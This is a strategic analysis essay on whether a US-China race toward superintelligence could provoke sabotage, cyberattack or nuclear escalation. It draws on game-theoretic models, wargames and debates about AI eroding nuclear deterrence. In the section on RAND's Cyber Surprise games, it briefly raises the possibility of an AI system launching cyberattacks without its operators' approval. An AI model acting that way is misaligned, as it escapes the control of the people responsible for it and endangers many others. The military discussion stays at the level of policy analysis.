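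The threat of sabotage could then restrain both countries. A country that accelerated alone would get 50 points instead of 70 if the other responded with sabotage, which is less than the 60 it would get by keeping to the baseline. This is roughly what supporters of MAIM hope for. But sabotage would benefit the attacker just as much against a cautious country as against a reckless one. If the attacker lost only 5 points by using it, each country would want to sabotage the other even if neither was accelerating. Their attacks would cancel out, and each would end up with 55 points instead of 60.

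### Root's model of mutual sabotage

Root's model assumes payoffs that make sabotage the better choice for both the United States and China in a single round, whatever the other does, even though cooperation would bring more economic growth.

This supports MAIM less than it first appears to. A threat deters the leader only if the leader can avoid the attack by holding back. In Root's one-round game, the rival attacks whether or not the leader, A, slows down, so slowing down makes A no safer.

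Root then adds repeated rounds, the possibility of preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons", destabilising weapons that a breakthrough in AGI might produce. Each makes the contest more unstable. Abraham and colleagues, however, find that repetition can help states cooperate. The difference may be that in their game a country that cheats faces punishment later, whereas a successful strike could leave its victim unable to punish anyone.

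The prospects improve when Root includes dangers that build up and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, misaligned systems, and the spread of the technology to others. These dangers could give the United States and China a reason to cooperate on nonproliferation. Of the race models described here, Root's is the only one in which the states can attack each other, so it is the most relevant to preventive war. But its basic game treats the two countries alike, even though the fear of falling behind depends on one being ahead.

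### The suicide region

The shared danger in Root's model can encourage cooperation, but Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it may have no restraining effect once a race is under way. Two states are close to building AGI, and each chooses when to deploy it. Tan calls deploying first "preemption", although neither state can attack the other. The state that deploys first pays an investment cost *I*. With probability *π* the system is safe and produces value *Y*, of which the other state receives a share *m*. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state *D*. The two payoffs are:

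- State that deploys first: (1 − *m*) × *π* × *Y* − (1 − *π*) × *D* − *I*
- State that follows: *m* × *π* × *Y* − (1 − *π*) × *D*

The catastrophe lowers both payoffs equally, so it doesn't affect which is higher. Suppose that *π* = 0.5, *Y* = 60, *D* = 100 and *I* = 10, and that the follower gets nothing. Deploying first is worth −30 and following is worth −50, so each state would rather deploy even though it expects a loss. If the catastrophe were twice as bad (*D* = 200), the payoffs would be −80 and −100, and deploying would still be better by 20.

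With these numbers and *D* = 100, a state prefers deploying to following once *Y* is above 20, but it expects to gain from deploying only if *Y* is above 120. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". The range widens as the catastrophe gets worse, because only its upper limit rises. A planner who cared about both countries would wait until *Y* was above 220.

Beliefs about safety can make the problem worse. If a state thinks its own system has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's only 50%, it has an extra reason to deploy first, worth 10 points when *D*, the size of the catastrophe, is 100. This "saviour premium" grows with *D*, so the people most worried about disaster may be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

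The result depends on a strong assumption that each state believes the other is certain to deploy an equally dangerous system even if it holds back itself, so waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. If both states waited, they could do more safety research, which in Tan's model makes the system safer. The argument therefore applies best to the end of a race between states that have given up on restraint. Abraham and colleagues describe an earlier stage, when states can still decide whether to race.

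Allowing attacks would make the size of the disaster matter again, because a state can avoid retaliation by not attacking. In Tan's example of a nuclear first strike, the attacker has a 50% chance of disarming its enemy and would otherwise lose 100 to retaliation. It should strike only if success is worth at least 120. This threshold rises with the damage from retaliation, which is why nuclear deterrence can work.

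But the danger from AI also changes the case for attacking. Suppose B cannot deploy a system before A does, so it must either accept A's deployment or stop it. Stopping it would also reduce the risk that A's system causes a catastrophe. If B thinks there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100 points, its expected loss rises from 25 points in the earlier example to 35. An attack that sets B back 20 points would then be worthwhile if it removed more than about 57% of the expected loss, down from 80%. The shared risk could therefore encourage a trailing state to attack, even though it does not stop states from racing.

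Tan's main remedies are to make a state pay for deploying an unsafe system and to share the benefits of a safe one. The first would require the state to put up collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, which Tan admits is impossible. In the example above, Tan's formula implies that the follower would have to receive about 45% of the benefits before both states would wait as long as the planner wants.

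Sharing the benefits would also weaken the case for attacking. If B expected a large enough share to cut its loss from A's victory from 100 points to 60, even a fully effective attack would save it only 15 points, less than the 20 it would lose by attacking. However, A would have to hand over B's share after becoming much stronger than B, so its promise to do so is vulnerable to the commitment problem unless the two states share control of the system before either has finished it.

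According to Tan, inspections could reduce the risk early in the race by showing each state that the other was still far from deploying AGI. Late in the race, they could show the trailing state that it was about to lose, provoking it to deploy an unsafe system at once. A trailing state with no system ready might instead sabotage or bomb the leader's project, if it could.

### When pausing is in a state's interest

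*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, reaches a more hopeful conclusion. A "frontrunner" and a "laggard" each choose once between racing towards superintelligence and pausing to make it safer. A state that wins safely gets 1, and a state whose rival wins safely gets 1 − *W*, where *W* measures how much the winner gains at the loser's expense. If the winner loses control of its system, both states lose *C*. Roussel and colleagues assume this happens 15% of the time if the winner raced and never if it paused. Racing makes a state more likely to win, and so does a larger lead.

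The result depends mainly on *C*. If the two states are level, the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas produce three outcomes:

- Below about 1.6, both states race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so the outcome depends on trust.
- Above about 8.9, both states pause whatever the other does.

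A government would therefore agree to pause only if it thought losing control was at least 1.6 times as bad as winning safely was good. If the winner's advantage were smaller (*W* = 0.7), this threshold would be only about 0.8. More uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence also makes a pause more attractive.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see loss of control as more harmful. They cite warnings from researchers, opinion polls, the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that several countries have since set up. This is evidence of greater concern, but a government can set up a safety institute and still race, and the evidence does not show how any government would weigh a catastrophe against defeat by its main rival.

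When one state is well ahead, the model can produce a fourth outcome called "subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses for safety and the laggard races to overtake it. If the frontrunner would win 88% of the time when both pause, subversion occurs for values of *C* between about 1.4 and 3.6, and the frontrunner's chance of winning falls to 62%.

Neither state can attack in this model, but the frontrunner would have a strong reason to. With *C* = 2, stopping the laggard from racing would be worth about 37% of the value of a safe win to the frontrunner. If the losses from carrying out sabotage were smaller than that, the frontrunner would pause its own project and attack its rival's. This is another way the leader could become the attacker, as Burdette and Demelash expect, although it would be acting partly to prevent an accident.

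The laggard could also be tempted to attack. If both states were racing, sabotage that brought the laggard level with the frontrunner would be worth about 0.32 to the laggard. That value would not depend on how bad a loss of control would be, because the chance of losing control is 15% whichever racing state wins. The frontrunner's reason to attack does grow as *C* rises, because it has paused and its rival has not.

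## How the rival's aim changes the risk of escalation

The leading state has to decide how to treat a rival before it knows what the rival wants. It can press the rival with threats, export controls and a military build-up, or reassure the rival by limiting its own project, providing more information and sharing the benefits. Either policy could prevent or cause an attack, depending on whether the rival is seeking security or dominance.

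### Two ways to start a war by mistake

The political scientist Robert Jervis described this problem in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In his spiral model, both states mainly want to be safe. B arms itself because it is afraid, A takes this for aggression and threatens B, and B arms further. Each government knows its own intentions are peaceful and assumes the other knows this too. A therefore sees no innocent reason for B to be afraid, and treats B's fear as a cover for ambition.

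In the deterrence model, B wants to expand and is not afraid of A. It looks for signs that A will not fight. If A makes concessions, B decides it can safely take more and keeps pushing until it demands something A will go to war over. A firm threat at the beginning would have prevented the war.

A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare calls the spiral and deterrence models "similar in kind and opposite in substance". In both, a government adopts a policy because it expects the other side to comply, but the policy leads to war instead. The mistaken policy is to threaten in the spiral model and to give way in the deterrence model.

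Jervis later linked each model to a world war, according to a summary of his article *War and Misperception* on adambrown.info. In the first model, states exaggerate one another's hostility although they could settle their differences. In the second, aggressors underestimate how willing other states are to fight. But historians still argue about whether fear or ambition drove Germany in 1914, despite decades of access to its archives. A government with four months to judge a rival's AI policy will know much less.

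Suppose A discovers B's hackers in one of its own data centres, cuts off B's supply of chips and threatens retaliation. As A intends, the threat gives B more to lose by attacking. But it may also convince B that A intends to dominate it, which strengthens B's reason to attack. If B is seeking security, the second effect can easily outweigh the first.

Better information would not stop every spiral. In Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals*, one type begins when a state "deliberately and wittingly" protects itself in a way that also threatens another state. State A might know that its superintelligence project frightens State B, and regret this, but continue because it fears falling behind. Explaining B's fears to A would achieve little, because A already knows about them.

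Charles Glaser, another political scientist, added that a rival can be both ambitious and afraid. Threats may hold back such a state's ambition while increasing its fear, and concessions may do the opposite. Glaser's point probably applies to many governments, including any that want more influence abroad and worry about staying in power at home.

### When reassurance is the better bet

The leader's choice can be reduced to three quantities:

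- *g* is the chance that the rival is dominance-seeking.
- *P* is the leader's loss if it presses a security-seeking rival.
- *E* is the leader's loss if it reassures a dominance-seeking rival.

Suppose that A loses nothing if its policy suits the rival it faces. Pressing then has an expected cost of (1 − *g*) × *P*, and reassurance has an expected cost of *g* × *E*. Reassurance is better when

*g* < *P* / (*P* + *E*)

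Suppose *P* = 60 and *E* = 40, so the threshold is 0.6. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that B seeks dominance, the expected loss is 30 points from pressing and 20 from reassurance. At 70%, it is 18 from pressing and 28 from reassurance. With these invented numbers, A should reassure B even if it thinks B is slightly more likely than not to want dominance, because pressing a frightened state does more harm than reassuring one that seeks dominance.

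People who agree about the rival can still disagree about the policy. Amodei believes that Chinese leadership in AI would gravely endanger the world, so he would presumably give *E* a high value. If *E* were 140, the threshold would fall to 0.3.

The possibility of nuclear war can move the threshold in either direction. Suppose that a nuclear war would cost A 1,000 points, and that the original 60 points leave it out. If only pressing a security-seeking rival creates this risk, the threshold rises:

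| Added chance of nuclear war from pressing a security-seeking rival | *P* | Reassurance is better when *g* is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 70 | 0.64 |
| 4% | 100 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 160 | 0.80 |

But reassuring a dominance-seeking rival could also end in nuclear war, if the rival eventually demanded something that A would fight to keep. If the chance of this were also 4%, *E* would rise to 80 and the threshold would be about 0.56, slightly lower than with no nuclear risk. The danger of nuclear war is therefore a reason to avoid whichever mistake is more likely to cause one, and does not by itself favour reassurance.

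A can also begin with a small concession. Suppose this would save A only 20 of the 60 points it loses by pressing a security-seeking rival, but A would lose only 5 points if B turned out to want dominance. The concession would then be better than pressing as long as *g* was below 0.8, so even a leader that is fairly suspicious of its rival may have good reason to try one.

A leader can combine pressing and reassurance, though the formula treats them as alternatives. A could threaten to retaliate if B sabotages A's project and offer B a share of the benefits if it doesn't. This suits Glaser's ambitious and frightened rival better than either policy alone. But measures that look defensive to A may still alarm B. If A makes its data centres impossible to sabotage, for example, B loses a way to stop a system it fears.

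### How states judge each other's aims

A government can improve its estimate of *g* by watching what the rival does, but only some actions are informative. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that states can reassure each other through costly signals, which are actions that a trustworthy state would risk for the sake of cooperation but an untrustworthy one would be less willing to take. He applies the theory to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's attempts to reassure the West.

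Suppose A puts *g* at 0.7 and asks B to let inspectors into its largest data centres. A thinks there is an 80% chance that B would agree if it seeks security, and a 20% chance if it seeks dominance. If B agrees, *g* falls to about 0.37, well below the original threshold of 0.6. If B refuses, *g* rises to about 0.9. A refusal would not prove that B wants dominance, because a frightened state might worry that the inspectors would pass the locations of its chips to A's air force.

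In November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) describes this modest agreement as a possible foundation for further restraint. It may well be useful, but it is poor evidence of either government's aims, because a state that wanted to dominate the world would also want to keep control of its own nuclear weapons.

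The same paper notes that the United States and China hold extremely negative views of each other's intentions. This makes them harder to reassure. If A had started with *g* at 0.9, B's agreement to inspections would have lowered it only to about 0.69, and A would still have chosen to press.

Scholars disagree about how much costly signals can help. Yoder and Haynes (2020) contrast the pessimism of offensive realists with the view that peaceful states should always be able to find a signal that is costly enough to be convincing but not so costly that sending it is reckless. There had been little empirical work on the question, so Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, although the players had much less at stake than governments do.

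AI makes such signals harder to find. Glaser argued that a state can reveal peaceful motives by buying weapons that are good for defence and bad for conquest. But an AI system that finds flaws in a state's own software can also find them in a rival's, so building one reveals little about motives. A signal that shows what B wants while it is behind may also not show what B would want if it had a superintelligence. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* adds that inspections deter cheating less as AGI seems to get closer, because less time remains to punish a state that cheats.

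### Where each kind of conflict can stop

An attack can begin the same way whatever the rival wants, but the rival's aim affects at what point the fighting can stop and which concession, if any, would stop it.

If B only wants to destroy the project, it can stop after any attack that works. A verifiable halt would also give B what it wants, and joint control of the project might too. The conflict is more likely to grow if A keeps rebuilding, because each time A moves its work to better-protected sites, B needs a more destructive weapon to achieve the same thing. Van Evera's *The Causes of Intense War* includes the hypothesis that states destroy what they cannot avoid destroying. For example, if A's data centres shared a power grid with several cities, B might black out those cities without wanting to harm their residents.

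A rival that wants to avoid domination may never attack, and would consider sabotage only if its other ways of keeping up seemed likely to fail. The leading power might satisfy it without giving up the AI project, by sharing the technology or by accepting limits that protected the rival's government from interference. But the rival would have to believe the leading power, and its fear may grow faster than its trust.

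This rival has the mildest aim of the four, but it could still start a nuclear war. Jervis thinks it is hard to see how ordinary misjudgements, which caused earlier wars, could cause a nuclear one, because leaders know how destructive it would be. But he warns that in the last stages of a deep conflict, leaders might come to see war as inevitable and a first strike as the only way to limit the destruction. A government that believed this would aim at missiles and command centres, and an offer to switch off some data centres would probably come too late.

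A rival that wants to dominate has some reason to avoid a general war, because it wants something left to control. It is more likely to steal, make demands and test A's reactions in small steps, stopping when it believes that going further would be too damaging to itself. A concession may end one crisis, but it also gives the rival reason to expect that its next demand will succeed. A rival with limited ambitions may be an exception, since it might be satisfied once it dominated its own region. A could not safely count on this, because a rival with larger ambitions would also promise to stop there.

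If a rival wants to destroy the leading state (A), no offer from A would satisfy it, and disarming would only make the attack easier. Mainly fear of retaliation can stop such a rival, so A's safety depends heavily on whether its second-strike force (nuclear weapons that would survive an attack) still works. The rival would also have good reason to skip the early steps of escalation, such as sabotaging a data centre, because they would put A's armed forces on alert. A long series of small attacks on AI projects is therefore evidence that a rival does not want to destroy A.

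But states can acquire that aim during a war. Van Evera notes that the Second World War in Europe began with months of almost bloodless waiting before becoming total, whereas the wars in Korea and Vietnam stayed limited. An attack on an AI project could also escalate or stay limited. If A responded by bombing B's military bases, B's leaders would have new losses to avenge and new dangers to remove, and might no longer be content with stopping the project.

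Delaney divides the case for MAIM into three claims, the last of which is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The rival's aim also affects this claim. Backing down could end the conflict if China attacked only to stop an American superintelligence, but it would help China succeed if China attacked to overtake the United States.

### Why intrusions are easy to misread

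Leaders usually have to infer a rival's aim from what its hackers do, which is difficult because hackers with different aims need the same access. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls this problem the cybersecurity dilemma. Breaking into a well-defended network can take months, so a state that might need access in a crisis has to get it in peacetime. It may want access for defensive reasons, such as learning whether the other state is planning an attack. But once its hackers are inside, they may also be able to delete files or shut down machines.

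If A finds B's hackers in one of its AI laboratories, there are at least three possible explanations. B might be spying to keep up, preparing to sabotage the project if it gets too close to superintelligence, or preparing for a war that will begin elsewhere. A can respond slowly to ordinary espionage without much risk, but if B is preparing for war, delay could be disastrous.

The best-known real example is Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by China. *Red Kraken*, a report on a war game by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the group kept long-term access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems, which analysts judged to be preparation for disruption in a crisis. Ordinary espionage is a less convincing explanation for these targets, since a water company has few secrets that would interest a foreign government.

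Even if that judgement is right, it does not show what China wants. China would find it useful to be able to disrupt American infrastructure whether it planned to seize Taiwan or only wanted to deter an American attack.

The CSIS game shows how an attacker could exploit this uncertainty. It involved a cyberattack on American ports, and CSIS thinks that even a three-day disruption could matter if troops and supplies had to leave through them. Senior officials would spend part of that time working out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already attacking. The attackers measured their success mainly by how much time they gained, and less by permanent damage. An American government that knew this might respond before it understood what was happening, which would be dangerous if the attack was only a signal.

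Advanced AI could make these risks worse. *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, a forum essay, points out that promises not to attack would be hard to enforce if an AI could break into systems undetected. Governments might also be more willing to start a war in computer networks because they believe it would stay there. The essay describes a possible long conflict of many small acts of sabotage, each kept just small enough to go unnoticed. It nevertheless concludes that AGI under its owner's control would not greatly increase the chance of war, partly because AI may eventually help defenders more than attackers. That conclusion is fairly optimistic, since it assumes that the owner can control the system.

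AI can also cause the mistake. Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, summarises an article in the American magazine *The National Interest* about an incident on 26 September 2026. An intelligence report produced with the help of AI misidentified a Chinese ship in the Middle East and claimed it was carrying material for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to intercept the ship before senior officials learned the report was wrong. If this second-hand account is accurate, people corrected the error in time.

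In the models in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025), public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation and private ones lead to conflict. If both governments know that an AI error caused a confrontation at sea, they can discuss it. If one government secretly and wrongly concludes that the other caused a failed training run, the other cannot correct the mistake because it does not know about it. Much AI sabotage would be covert, so many of the misperceptions would probably be private.

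Better intelligence would not always make war less likely, though. Van Evera notes in *What Were They Thinking?* that a state unaware that it is in danger may refrain from a war it would start if it knew. For example, B might leave A's project alone because it underestimates how close A is to finishing. But Van Evera thinks misperceptions raise the risk of war more often than they lower it.

Rivals that relied on the threat of sabotage would have to watch each other very closely. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* predicts scrutiny "with an intensity verging on paranoia" and warns of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". It suggests thinking of superintelligence instead as the result of many steps. If no single step is decisive, a government that misjudges one has less reason to think it must act at once.

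Researchers disagree about whether more time before AGI arrives would reduce the risk of escalation. Sarah Kreps, in a publication with colleagues, argues that the danger comes largely from the long period before AGI, when nobody knows what it will be able to do. Faster development might therefore make relations more stable by ending the uncertainty sooner. But it would also give rivals less time to learn about each other's aims, and they might not like what they eventually found.

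In RAND's *AGI Rideout* (2026), David Frelinger and Karl Mueller argue that governments have only a limited ability to control the pace and should prepare to get through a dangerous period that may be long. They compare this period to the change in nuclear forces between the 1950s and the late 1960s. At first, each superpower feared a surprise attack that would disarm it. Once both had weapons that could survive such an attack, they could wait and gather information in a crisis. A misread signal became less likely to cause a war, even though neither side trusted the other much more. A similar change in AI would help with every kind of rival, because it would not depend on guessing the rival's aim correctly.

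### What crisis games add

No two nuclear powers have yet confronted each other over superintelligence, so researchers use games to study how people might behave if they did. The most direct of these is RAND's Breakwater, in which the United States and China compete to develop advanced AI and researchers examine when a competitor might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other down. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) describes two reasons for such an attack: to secure a lead and to keep the other side from reaching AGI first.

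Breakwater also tests how players' beliefs about the pace and direction of AI development affect the risks they will accept, and which conditions make the competition more or less stable. RAND presents the results of the early games as initial observations and hypotheses, so they cannot yet be used to forecast what governments would do.

Another set of RAND games gives more detail about the beliefs that can lead to escalation. In the "Cyber Surprise" scenario, American intelligence learns that China has an AI system, LING MAO, that can find and repair flaws in software. As China fixes the flaws, the United States begins to lose its long-standing access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit Taiwan and American banks, factories and telecommunications, but the evidence that China is responsible is inconclusive. Analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials played the president's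 main national security advisers in six sessions.

According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the games, many participants wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it disappeared. Others suggested stealing the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it". They feared a lasting change in the balance of power and thought this could justify the risk of retaliation. But they lacked reliable information about what the Chinese system could do and how far American companies had got with similar ones. They also could not rule out that an AI system had launched the attacks without its operators' approval.

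The players were trying to protect the United States, and their fear was enough to make many of them favour an attack. This fits the spiral model well. China's repairs to its own software were defensive, but they looked threatening because they closed off American access. The later cyberattacks weaken the comparison, since the players also had reason to think that China had already attacked them.

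Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports a similar pattern in Intelligence Rising, a board game in which teams usually represent four governments or companies. In the game, governments that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying a radically transformative system. The developers say this concern has grown over time.

Players in other games struggled to decide how to respond to an attack. RAND ran seven sessions of a scenario in which China exploits American anger about AI and then moves on to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Because protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attacks overlapped, players found it hard to identify who was responsible in time to act. Harding and Dickson, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, found from games about destructive cyberattacks that American policymakers had no coherent framework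 for thinking about cyber conflict. A rival that used sabotage as a limited warning therefore could not rely on Washington to understand it as one.

Games are weak evidence of how often governments would attack, because players risk nothing and the designers have already put them in a crisis. They are better evidence of which arguments people find persuasive under pressure. In Cyber Surprise, those arguments were mostly that an opportunity was closing and that the loss would be permanent. But the players were all acting as American officials, so the games are much weaker evidence of how leaders in Beijing would reason in the same position.

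## Whether advanced AI could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent

The players in RAND's Cyber Surprise games feared an irreversible loss. Nuclear weapons give a state that falls behind in AI some protection against this, because its rival may still be unable to attack it safely. If B, the trailing state, can destroy several of A's cities whatever A does first, A cannot invade B or overthrow its government without suffering more damage than most leaders would accept. B then has much less reason to attack A's AI project. In the rule for attacking, the strength of B's nuclear force helps determine *q*, the chance that A gains a decisive advantage and uses it against B.

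### What a disarming attack would require

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, asked in a 2025 article for *Foreign Affairs* whether AI would end mutual assured destruction. In a later interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Lalwani described three ways a state with advanced AI could defeat a rival's second-strike force. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the command and communication systems the rival needs to order a launch. Or it could build defences that stop the rival's missiles in flight.

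Whichever method A chooses has to work almost perfectly. Suppose B has 12 missile submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and A has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, A has only about a 32% chance of destroying all 112. To be 99% sure of destroying them all, it would need about a 99.99% chance of destroying each one. In reality the failures would probably cluster, since software that misidentified one decoy as a launcher might misidentify dozens. Winter-Levy points out that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so one surviving submarine could ruin A's victory.

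### Finding submarines and launchers

*Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, an Arms Control Association article about a book by the RAND researcher Edward Geist, quotes two strong statements of the danger. Paul Bracken suggests that AI could combine data from many kinds of sensors to give armed forces the near-complete awareness that strategists have long predicted. James Johnson thinks AI could greatly improve armed forces' ability to find and destroy submarines and mobile missiles, possibly without using nuclear weapons.

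*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how advanced AI might overcome a nuclear deterrent. Satellites with radar that works at night and through cloud could spot the faint wakes that moving submarines sometimes leave on the surface. Others could use lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, to find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine, because the satellites would only catch glimpses of it. The same radar satellites could track launchers on land.

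AI might also lead to better sensors. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, notes that superconductors are extremely sensitive to the magnetic disturbance a metal hull creates. Researchers are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would be easier to use at sea, but nobody has confirmed a breakthrough.

Winter-Levy doubts that any of this would expose every submarine at once. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, most radar is useless under water, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. B could jam A's sensors, play recordings of submarines through underwater speakers, or keep its submarines close to home, where A would struggle to maintain a network of drones. Winter-Levy cites a study in which Tom Stefanick expects missile submarines to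 remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

Mobile launchers are probably more vulnerable. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and AI is well suited to sorting through them. A would not need a launcher's exact position if AI could narrow the search to an area small enough to bombard entirely with nuclear weapons. But Lalwani describes very cheap countermeasures, such as hanging nets over roads and building dummy launchers. In a crisis, B could also shoot down satellites to create gaps in A's coverage. B could do most of this without AI as good as A's.

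### Disabling the order to retaliate

A might stop B from giving the order to fire its weapons, rather than destroy them. The American nuclear command system is made up of more than 150 systems, including satellites, radars, command posts and radio links, and Lalwani says many parts of it are already vulnerable. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to make a difference, even if it only delayed B's response while A hunted for B's submarines and launchers. Pimpale thinks A is unlikely to hack B's early-warning systems outright, but could use flaws found by AI to slow them down or make B's officers doubt them. A could also give B less warning by firing submarine-launched missiles on low trajectories, which can travel 2,000 kilometres in about 10 minutes.

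In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon replies that B can disconnect its nuclear systems from outside networks much more thoroughly than states do today. Where it must use radio, it can combine strong encryption with random codes printed on paper. The damage from a cyberattack would also usually be temporary, so A would still have to destroy B's weapons or remove its government before the systems recovered.

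Even a complete loss of communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to trigger retaliation if its leaders were dead. A state that fears AI-assisted hacking has good reason to adopt similar arrangements, though they increase the risk of a mistaken launch.

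### Missile defence and the price of weapons

To stop B's missiles, A would have less than 30 minutes to track objects moving at around 20 times the speed of sound, tell the real warheads from the decoys and hit them. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. If one of B's submarines survived and fired 200 warheads, a defence that stopped 95% of them would still let ten through.

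Pimpale mainly argues that the obstacle has always been money, and that AI could remove it. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, B can always afford to overwhelm A's defences. If AI reduced the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while B's missiles cost the same as before, A could afford to outbuild B and place tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build by the mid-2030s, mostly by automating the work of engineers and administrators.

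This example does not quite fit his forecast. The price of an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000, which is a hundredfold reduction. A tenfold reduction would only bring the price down to that of the missile, and B could then still gain the upper hand with decoys, which are much cheaper than interceptors.

The forecast tenfold fall in costs would itself be hard to achieve. Pimpale examines two companies that launch rockets, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% to 48% of their spending, and administration about another fifth. If AI did all of that work for free, the cost of producing and launching the rockets would remain. That is 31% to 51% of the total, so total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To reach a factor of ten, AI would also have to remove roughly 70% to 80% of the production costs. Pimpale argues that this is plausible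 because many expensive components contain cheap materials and a lot of engineering time. For example, a star tracker, which a satellite uses to determine its orientation, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

Fearon's reply would hold even if the interceptors were nearly free, because B does not have to use missiles. It could smuggle small nuclear devices into A's territory, perhaps along drug routes, or release underwater drones near A's ports. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defence. A could also use AI to look for smuggled bombs, but it could never be sure it had found them all.

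### What AI could not know or test

In arguments about superintelligence, one side can easily keep inventing new powers for the AI. Fearon points out that if people may imagine any ability that physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI research everywhere. Racing to get such powers first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. He instead tries to identify things that no AI could do.

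A's AI cannot predict where B will send its launchers if B's commanders choose the destinations at random, for example by flipping coins in a closed room. A might still find the launchers after they have moved, so B also needs camouflage nets and decoys.

A disarming attack would also need thousands of steps by sensors, missiles, software and people to go right, and A could never rehearse it against the real target. Air traffic systems are extremely complicated too, but their operators learn from millions of flights, while A would have only one attempt. Its simulations would depend on guesses about secret systems, and it would have no good way to check whether its AI's estimate of success was right. Winter-Levy argues that malware would be hard to rehearse too, because testing it on B's real command network could look like the start of an attack.

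According to Fearon, Geist's 2023 book goes further and uses results from computer science to argue that combining the necessary sensor data is an intractable problem, meaning that no computer could solve it in a useful amount of time. B can use decoys to make the problem as hard as it likes. Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far. Results of this kind usually concern exact solutions to the hardest cases, and a computer can often find an approximate answer quickly. However, an approximate answer is much less useful to a state that has to find every submarine.

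Geist also expects AI to help the side hiding. A review in Insight Turkey describes his idea of "fog-of-war machines", which would combine AI-generated fakes with false signals and radar deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* contrasts this with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's fear that a rival's superintelligence could create an opportunity for a disarming strike. If Geist is right, better AI on both sides could make each less certain of what it sees.

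For these reasons, a first strike is very unlikely to be reliable against a state that has prepared for one. They apply less strongly to a state that has few submarines or badly protected communications, or that believes it is safe and stops trying to improve.

### Whether B would have time to respond

Most of B's countermeasures take months or years, so Winter-Levy thinks the outcome depends on whether A's AI produces military advantages faster than B can adapt. The Cold War provides a partial precedent. From about the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was surprisingly good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to respond, but the United States never came close to being able to destroy the entire Soviet nuclear force.

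Rapid scientific progress could create a more dangerous gap. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensing ten times faster, so that the next decade brings a century's worth of progress. Before the US Navy had deployed the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, the technology for finding them would be 50 years ahead of what its planners had expected at the end of the submarines' lives. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and they stress that good measurements of AI's effect on science are still scarce.

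B would notice some breakthroughs more easily than others. A cannot secretly launch thousands of satellites or fill the ocean with drones, so B would probably have time to react. But if A's AI became much better at analysing data that A already collected, B would see no change and might go on trusting its launchers after A had learned to find them.

A would also need time for its armed forces to test the new methods, rewrite their plans and persuade political leaders to rely on them. Delaney thinks that if A attacked too soon, even exotic methods would leave B some weapons. For example, if A used tiny drones to jam B's missile launchers with small explosions, he thinks dozens of warheads could still survive and B would probably fire them.

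### Wrestling matches and auctions

Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which the bids are risks of nuclear war. The weaker side can keep bidding even after its army has lost, so the result depends heavily on which side cares more about the stakes.

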